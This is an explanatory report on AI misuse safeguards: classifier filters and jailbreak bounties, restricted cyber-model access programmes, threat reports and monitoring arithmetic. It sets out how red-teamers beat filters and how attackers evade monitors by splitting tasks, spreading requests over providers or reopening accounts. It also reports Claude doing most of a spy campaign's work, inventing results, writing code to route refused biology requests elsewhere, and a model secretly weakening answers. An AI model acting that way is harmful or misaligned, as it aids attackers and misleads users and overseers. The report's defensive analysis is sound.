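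| Version with probe, 2026 | About 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One serious flaw, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% |

Red-teamers could earn up to $15,000 by getting the prototype to answer ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None succeeded on all ten, but the prototype refused 44% of what people asked, and no company could sell a model like that. The improved version solved most of that problem. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, few enough that they could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

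The 86% figure is the attacks' success rate against a model with ordinary safety training but no filter. The researchers had already discarded attacks that failed even on a model without that training, so ordinary attempts at misuse would succeed less often.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filter held for the first five days of a week-long public demo. In the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could fix a weakness once it noticed one.

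For the 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues counted as a serious flaw any attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found one in 198,000 attempts, or about 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. One flaw is weak evidence of an improvement. At the old rate, the same number of attempts would turn up about 3.7 flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for lower cost is much stronger, because the researchers ran the system on a month of real traffic.

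Anthropic says the refusal rate fell 87%, which is correct relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the previous generation of filters had already reached 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, so the latest redesign reduced refusals by about a third. These rates are also for a narrow filter on weapons questions, while Fable 5's filters cover far more subjects and are triggered much more often.

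Fable 5's results looked strong at launch. On ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, though this only measures whether it recognises hacking that nobody is trying to hide. In a harder test, of deliberate evasion, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests using 30 published jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. A bug bounty, in which Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

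### How much effort it takes to defeat a filter

Government testers have had more success. The UK AI Security Institute tested more than 30 leading models and found all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). But Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. UKTN (2025) put the increase at roughly 40-fold. Protection varied a good deal between companies.

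Filters have continued to fail since that report. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute also made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first round of testing.

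That is hard to reconcile with the bug bounty's 1,000 hours unless the testers' skill matters more than their time. The same thing happened with an earlier two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The number of hours spent on red-teaming therefore means little unless we know who did the testing and what tools they used.

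A jailbreak that takes several hours of expert work will deter someone acting on impulse, but not a criminal group that expects to earn millions. Once somebody publishes the technique, using it takes the next attacker almost no effort. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale that accounts for this in jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

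Anthropic doesn't claim its filters are unbreakable. It wants any remaining jailbreak to be slow and costly enough that Anthropic can catch the attacker before the technique is used at scale. This requires watching accounts as well as filtering answers. Nobody knows how often this works, and Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that evidence on how well safeguards work in practice is limited.

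### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag harmless conversations if malicious ones are rare. Take an invented example. Out of 10 million conversations, 100 are malicious. The filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore stops 99 malicious conversations and flags about 50,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

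$$\frac{0.99 \times 100}{0.99 \times 100 + 0.005 \times 9{,}999{,}900} \approx \frac{99}{50{,}099} \approx 0.2\%$$

or roughly one in 500.

Improving the catch rate hardly changes this. A filter that caught every attack would stop one more, and about one flag in 500 would still be right. Reducing false positives helps much more. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, which Cunningham and colleagues measured, the filter would flag about 5,000 harmless conversations, and one flag in 52 would be right. At 5%, it would flag 500,000, and only about one flag in 5,000 would be right.

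In the example, the filter interrupts about 505 harmless conversations for each malicious one it stops. A company that banned everyone whose conversation triggered it would ban about 500 innocent people for each attacker. Handing the request to a weaker model does less harm when the filter is wrong. If each interruption loses the user a dollar's worth of time and quality, the filter is worthwhile when a prevented misuse would have done more than about $505 of expected harm, which an attack on a hospital would easily exceed.

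The example oversimplifies in two ways. First, it treats each malicious conversation as a single attempt, but a real attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 69 tries. Those tries would also trigger the filter dozens of times, which is a much better reason to investigate an account than one flag. Second, it spreads false alarms evenly over all users, when in reality most people never see one and a virologist may see them throughout the day.

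### What the filters cost honest users

Anthropic said at launch that the filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Because it is an average, it also doesn't show how much the effect varied between users. Biologists could hardly use Fable 5 for their work, while people who used it to write business software might never have noticed the filters.

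Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology. A narrower filter would have taken weeks or months longer, and the company preferred to give people outside biology the model in the meantime. Researchers complained about the false positives. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

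The safeguards also have drawbacks unrelated to the quality of answers. Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests, and promised not to train on the data. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. The company charges for these blocks on biology, distillation and AI development requests, where it says false positives are rarest. It doesn't charge for them on hacking requests, which suggests that the hacking filter makes more mistakes.

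The angriest reaction was to a hidden safeguard. When Fable 5 detected a request aimed at building frontier AI models, it gave a less effective answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, but that was over 300 pages long, and few customers read a document of that length. After an outcry, the company apologised and told the magazine WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. By 11 June it had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus.

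Hiding a filter can make it harder for attackers to learn which requests to disguise, but a secretly weakened answer can mislead honest users in a way that a refusal can't. A researcher might discard a good idea because the model's code for it failed, or publish a measurement of the model's ability that actually reflects the filter. Users who know that a company secretly weakens answers also have reason to doubt every poor answer.

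This safeguard also had the unusual purpose of not speeding up rival developers, who Anthropic worried might build equally dangerous models with weaker protections. The people it blocks may have no wish to harm anyone, so it is more a small private limit on AI development than a misuse safeguard, and Anthropic imposes that limit on its competitors but not on itself.

### The August revision and later models

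Fable 5 was offline for part of June because of US export controls, and returned with an additional classifier, described in a later section. Anthropic changed the biology filter in August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. To make this version, Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier.

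Someone who pastes in blood test results and asks what a high white cell count means should now get an answer from Fable 5, as should a student revising for a biology exam or a doctor with a clinical question. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

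The remaining restrictions are harder to narrow because the work is dual-use. The developers of the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, started from toxic components of snake venom. With better training data, a filter can learn that a question about blood tests is harmless, but it still can't tell whether a user who claims to be a virologist is telling the truth. Anthropic therefore plans to check users' identities, and it has opened a verification programme for life science organisations.

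Later models have kept the same arrangement. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic reports that its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still block more requests than those on Opus 5. It also reports no evidence of a jailbreak at the top level of its severity scale. On all the Fable models, including the current 5.2, flagged requests about biology or AI development go to Opus 5, and flagged hacking requests go to Opus 4.8. No model answers attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

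Anthropic has also added similar filters to cheaper models as those models have improved. Opus 5 doesn't pass biology questions to another model, because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 of the long research projects that worry the company most. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is better at biology, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 now has biology filters similar to Fable 5's.

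Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models would miss. Once those models can find the same flaws, it wants to let Fable 5 look for them too, because defenders need to find flaws to fix them. If the UK institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag held for Fable 5, open-weight models would match its June hacking abilities between October 2026 and January 2027.

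## Giving the strongest models to vetted defenders first: Project Glasswing

Two months before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had a model with similar hacking skills but did not have filters it considered strong enough for a public release. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would withhold this model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and give it to organisations that build or run important software. Through this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers got a similar model, which is one way to use Toner's adaptation buffer.

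*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch statement, says that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. It found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. It found another in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

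Vetting users can also settle cases that a filter can't. The network engineer from the Fable 5 example could show that she works for the company that owns the server.

### Who got in, and on what checks

Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 other organisations. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

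On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

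A week later these partners could switch to Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with the hacking filters lifted, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic replaced the invitation-style programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
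|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Photo ID, sometimes a live selfie; business registration for organisations | Also proof of the team's work or accreditation, and staff background checks | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
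| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to the third level. At every level Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities, and the biology filters stay on. It normally keeps users' data and has people review automated safety flags, though some organisations are exempt from data retention. It can withdraw access at any time. Anthropic relies on the organisation's own statement that it meets some of the security requirements, such as background checks.

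The US government has become more involved over time. Anthropic discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with officials around the time of the launch. By late April, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had access to the model, and the Treasury wanted access too. Officials also took part in planning the June expansion.

On 12 June, the government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the defenders. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, but other American and foreign partners had to wait longer. A hospital supplier that relied on Mythos 5 to check its code would have lost access for at least two weeks.

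### OpenAI's version

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, but began with a model that was already public. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), verified defenders got fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive, with little gain in skill.

OpenAI shows the difference with two requests. When a user asks for a demonstration attack on a published flaw, the public version refuses, but the version for verified defenders writes one for a test system. When the user asks to try the attack on a live website, the version for verified defenders also refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead.

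In August OpenAI divided access into Daybreak Blue, which removes the external filters from a general model, and Daybreak Red, which provides models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced hacking requests:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
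| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself had learned to refuse them, so OpenAI had to train another model to help the professionals. The test covers only advanced requests, so Blue may still help a good deal with ordinary defensive work.

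OpenAI's checks resemble Anthropic's: identity verification, monitoring, legal attestations and, since September, a hardware security key for individuals. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak Red, whereas Anthropic gives them only its lowest level of access.

### From a finished patch to the full model

Researchers call the general strategy differential access, which means shaping who can use a dangerous capability so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It has three main versions. Developers can promote access to low-risk capabilities, even by publishing the model. They can manage access to riskier ones by vetting users. For the most dangerous capabilities, they can deny access by default and admit only a few selected users.

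The developer also has to consider the defender. How many people depend on it, and could it keep the model secure? A large cloud company does well on both counts. A small water utility is important to its town but may have no security staff, so strict vetting excludes an organisation that badly needs help. A developer can still help the utility without giving it the model. The options run from finished results to nearly unrestricted use:

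| What the defender receives | Example from 2026 | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of flaws that the developer found | Anthropic's scans of open-source software | Owners of private code, and maintainers with no time to act on a report |
| A tool that returns findings and suggested fixes | Claude Security, a code scanner, running Mythos 5 | Firms without a business plan that includes it, and testers who need to try an attack |
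| A model with some safeguards lifted | Defense Access, Daybreak Blue | People who can't prove who they are or what they do, and professional attack testers |
| A model that will write attacks | Red Team Access, Daybreak Red | Defenders without the required evidence or security controls |

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues for the second option. A customer who can receive only a patch or an alert cannot ask the model for an attack. But an attacker who can point the scanner at somebody else's code can still use a list of its flaws, so the provider still has to check who its customers are and what they scan.

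### Flaws found and flaws repaired

With the model, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the two versions contain different code.

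The partners have not published how many of their 10,000 flaws they repaired. The best figures are for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. It sends some findings to outside security firms for confirmation before reporting them, and reports others directly to the software's maintainers without that check. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts each stage. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May figures for reports and patches, which give a baseline:

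| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled between the two dates, even though the share of flaws repaired doubled. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 more a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some reports are wrong and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly.

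Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. It doesn't explain how it calculated this, but if it counted only completed repairs, the average leaves out unpatched flaws, which are probably harder to fix. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Companies can patch their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches on the dashboard by November. Anthropic attributes much of this difference to the companies fixing their own software. At least for repairs, control of the code seems to matter more than having the strongest model.

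By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines confirmed flaws to include duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic also lowered some of its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates.

The model's severity ratings are less reliable. In May the reviewers agreed with a high or critical rating in only 62% of cases. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that when Claude and the maintainers had rated the same findings, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, also found 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger when its dashboard showed 421.

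Security researcher Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. In the meantime, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Anyone can later check the published details against the fingerprint, so Anthropic can't rewrite a finding afterwards. A match doesn't show that the finding was important, or even correct.

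How long a head start defenders need also depends on how fast maintainers patch flaws. If open-weight models followed Mythos Preview by the four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute estimated, they would have caught up between early August and early November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

### The unauthorised users

The restriction failed on the day of the announcement. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview that day and used it regularly for two weeks. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group combined that person's credentials with information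 from a data breach at another company.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that nobody would notice. If so, monitoring for malicious requests was unlikely to catch them, and Anthropic would have had to notice that unauthorized people were using the account.

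The Next Web raised the obvious objection to the June expansion: every new organisation is another possible leak. Suppose that each one has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

for *n* organisations, which comes to about 40% for 50 of them and 87% for 200. The 1% is invented, but any fixed risk adds up in this way.

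Stricter account security can lower the risk per organisation, and Anthropic now requires it. However, those rules apply to customers, and the April group got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors. The better reply is that leaked access does much less damage than leaked model weights, because Anthropic can close an account when it discovers the intruder but can't recall a copy of the model.

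### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, is a test of what defenders gain by finding a flaw first. Security researchers who audited it with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

News of the PHP flaw spread before the fixes were released. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects the warnings from 21 October, the day the PHP team released them. A PHP developer had told site owners that updating was the only real protection, so until the fixes came out, a cautious owner's best option was to take the site offline. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Amazon later traced one attempted attack to 17 October,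 four days before the fixes.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation by 26 October. Large hosting companies can protect many sites at once. On the day of the release, *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Stewart, 2026) told the company's customers that they did not need to do anything.

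The defenders' head start helped. The PHP team was able to prepare a fix because researchers had reported the flaws privately. Without that warning, the team might have first learned of the flaws from an attack. But five days without a known attack don't show that the head start prevented a disaster. The flaws may have been hard to exploit at scale, the shutdowns may have helped, and some attackers may have gone unnoticed. This also wasn't a test of Project Glasswing, since the researchers used other companies' models, and the reports don't establish that they needed restricted versions.

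The case does expose a gap in restricted access. Knowledge of the flaws leaked, and even the strictest vetting of model users would not have prevented that. Glasswing has produced thousands of similar secrets, each known to at least a reviewer or a maintainer. The longer a flaw goes unrepaired, the more likely it is to leak or to be found independently by an attacker.

### Who chooses the defenders

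Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes another objection. Security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need the best models, and AI companies decide who gets them. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A competitor that wasn't invited had to use a weaker model. Anthropic also sells a security product, Claude Security, so it decides which of its possible competitors may build on Mythos 5.

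Published criteria reduce this power. Under the October rules, a small testing firm can see what evidence it needs, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. OpenAI states that a purchase alone does not guarantee access to its specialist model. A firm that one company rejects can also apply to the other. Still, neither company lets applicants appeal to anyone outside it, and the US government also has a say over foreign applicants for the most sensitive work. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best organization to run such projects. That would address the conflict of interest, provided the body could overrule Anthropic on who gets access.

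Small organisations have a different complaint, which is that they are left out. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations to the project. Its main answer is that fixing a flaw in shared software protects everyone who installs the fix, so a clinic doesn't need Mythos 5 if the maker of its patient database has it.

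For everything else, the companies rely on intermediaries. In August Anthropic began working with security firms to put Mythos 5 inside products that clinics and utilities already use, and announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar partner programme. This seems better than vetting every clinic, because a clinic without security staff would get little from direct access. The clinic still needs somebody to install the patches, which credits for an AI model don't pay for.

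## Detecting and banning malicious users: the AI companies' threat reports

Some attackers get past an AI company's filters, and others lie to pass its identity checks. Companies therefore also monitor what accounts do over days or weeks, and ban the users they judge malicious. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Monitoring can catch an attack that can't be recognized from any single request, but the user has usually received some help by the time a pattern is visible.

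### From a flag to a ban

An investigation can start when a classifier detects a forbidden request, or when the company's automated systems flag an account that hides its location behind a proxy service, which relays traffic through another country. It can also start with a tip. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after the research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted the company.

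Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same people, which they can identify by shared servers or nearly identical instructions. In one case, Anthropic connected about 70 seemingly independent news websites to a single account. This step matters because banning one account does little to stop someone who has thousands. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

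Once the investigators understand an operation, the company bans the accounts. Where appropriate, it warns the victims and passes technical details to the authorities and other companies. It also uses the case to improve its classifiers. If an account's activity is only suspicious, Anthropic can ask the user to prove their identity, and can ban the account if they fail.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

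In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The group's operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude scanned networks, found flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

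Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic eventually detected the group because its activity was so persistent. At its peak, the group sent several requests per second, far more than a person could type. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers had already extracted data from at least one technology company and had apparently handed lasting access to other teams. Being warned helped these victims more than the bans did, because banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network.

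The ten-day investigation was fast, but Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can tell how long the group worked unnoticed.

### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's latest report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them show how much the outcomes varied:

| User and aim | What Claude did | How Anthropic noticed | What had already happened |
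|---|---|---|---|
| Russian spies targeting Ukraine and its supporters | Ran phishing, and rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Anthropic doesn't say | Theft of mail from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 national identity records |
| A French-speaking activist attacking European political groups | Helped develop attacks and managed other AI agents | Anthropic doesn't say | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
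| A consultant building phone surveillance for Mali's intelligence service | Did most of the software engineering | Anthropic doesn't say | A system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards |
| Virologists seeking funds to make chikungunya more transmissible | Nothing at first, because a classifier blocked the exchanges | The classifier's flag, in May 2026 | No known harm, but the research continued |
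| A researcher adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped plan experiments and analyse data, on two weak models | Anthropic doesn't say | Several weeks of help, over thousands of messages |

Anthropic blocked the first chikungunya request, but the activist worked for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. The activist combined stolen data with earlier leaks and published a service on the dark web where anyone could look up a political movement's associates by name. Anthropic can cut off the stolen keys, but it can't take back information that people have already read there. Some news coverage, such as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), summed up the report as a series of blocked attempts, which is inaccurate for the activist's case.

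The Malian surveillance system runs on local computers with AI models other than Claude, so the ban stopped further engineering help but left the surveillance in place. The consultant had designed the system to produce a file on any phone number without the court order that Malian law requires for some of the records.

In the chikungunya case, the filter blocked a request, and investigators who followed it up found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and helped take down the relays, but the operator was back within days. The operator then changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to another company's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude later also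 helped edit the virologists' research papers, which described the changes to the virus in terms of lost functions.

Filters on Anthropic's better models limited the bird flu researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which can't do expert biology. Anthropic therefore judged the uplift (how much more the researcher could do with Claude than without it) to be limited. But another customer got Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the proposal was about weakening a virus.

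It isn't clear that any of these biologists meant harm. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't claim they intended harm. They hid who they were, which is suspicious, but a scientist with an innocent project in an unsupported country would also have to do so to use Claude.

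### What other companies can see

An AI company can see a user preparing an operation, but not what the user then does elsewhere. Other companies see different parts. The Russian spies in Anthropic's report redirected hotel guests' Wi-Fi traffic to infect their devices, and Microsoft described the same method in July 2026. When two companies find the same technique by observing different parts of an operation, their reports are more believable together than either is alone.

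Another of the September cases began when OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender its monitoring had caught on its own platform. Anthropic then found an account producing political posts about Kenya in batches of 50. The user had asked Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. The posts praised the energy minister for stopping an electricity price rise, and apparently reached no real audience. Anthropic removed the account. Without OpenAI's tip, the user might have continued using Claude.

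### Why an unreliable monitor can be enough

Companies can't yet make a model that always refuses harmful requests. Greenblatt (2024), in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, argues that they may not need one to prevent a biological attack. Would-be terrorists who aren't experts would probably need hundreds of answers to build a weapon, and the company has to catch only one of their requests to ban them and call the police.

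In Greenblatt's proposal, the ordinary model has little knowledge of biology. Users who need more than that submit a passport or similar proof of identity, and pay perhaps five times the normal price for a separate model. Several monitors check the traffic. Some might receive only the question, others only the answer or a paraphrase, so an attacker would have to evade all of them without much chance to practise. People then read the exchanges that the monitors rate as most suspicious.

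If each harmful request has an independent chance *p* of detection, the chance that an attacker completes *n* requests unnoticed is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each request has a 5% chance of detection, an attacker who needs 50 requests has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of avoiding detection. A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 harmful requests therefore still catches about 92% of attackers before they finish. Greenblatt's example uses 100 requests, which raises the share caught to 99.4%.

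Greenblatt assumes that people can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. For them to see 5% of harmful requests, the monitor has to be 50 times as likely to select a harmful request as an average one. This is fairly easy when the harmful request is about weaponising a virus and most of the others are about coursework.

At that rate, if 200 groups tried, about one would still get through. Greenblatt proposes monitoring the number of cases. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company would have to close the service or make detection much more reliable. This works only if none of the first few attackers succeeds.

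Greenblatt also proposes a test in which a team of biologists and AI experts would attempt about 50 varied harmful requests. The safeguards would pass only if the team was very likely to get caught. Most published tests don't measure whether users get caught. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got workable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. That is good evidence that the models don't reliably refuse. To test Greenblatt's argument, the investigators would also have to record how many of their accounts the companies flagged, and how soon.

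The argument gets weaker as models improve. If an attacker needs only five answers, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 77%. Greenblatt acknowledges that a few brilliant answers might be enough, though he doubts it. One reader replied that a handful of missed requests could be dangerous if the model is better than human experts. The reader added that developers might eventually have to "simply refrain from training such dangerous models", which would be a limit on development adopted because a misuse safeguard had failed.

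Hacking is different because one more AI answer to a hacker rarely causes a catastrophe. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so the danger is that AI makes hacking much cheaper. Greenblatt suggests that a company could keep the damage below $100 million even if it missed tens of thousands of criminal requests. But hacking skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming skill, so the company would have to monitor its main service, where it may not be able to ask every customer for a passport.

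### Splitting the work

The 8% figure depends on each request being an independent gamble. Invented figures show how much difference that makes over 50 requests:

| Assumption | Attackers who finish unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance of detection | 8% |
| Splitting the task makes each request look harmless, so the chance falls to 1% | About 60% |
| Half of attackers know how to avoid the monitor entirely, and the rest face a 10% chance | About 50% |

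In the last row, the average chance of detection is still 5%, but half of the attackers have no chance of being detected. A company that measured only the average would think its monitor was much safer than it is.

Attackers are even harder to detect when they use several providers. If an attacker sends ten requests to each of five companies, and each request has a 1% chance of detection, each company has only about a 10% chance of detecting any of them. The companies would have to combine what they know to see the whole task.

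The calculation also assumes that a ban ends the attack. At the original 5%, an attacker who can open a new account after every ban would finish all 50 requests after losing two or three accounts. Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, but they don't stop someone who steals the credentials of a legitimate customer who has already passed them.

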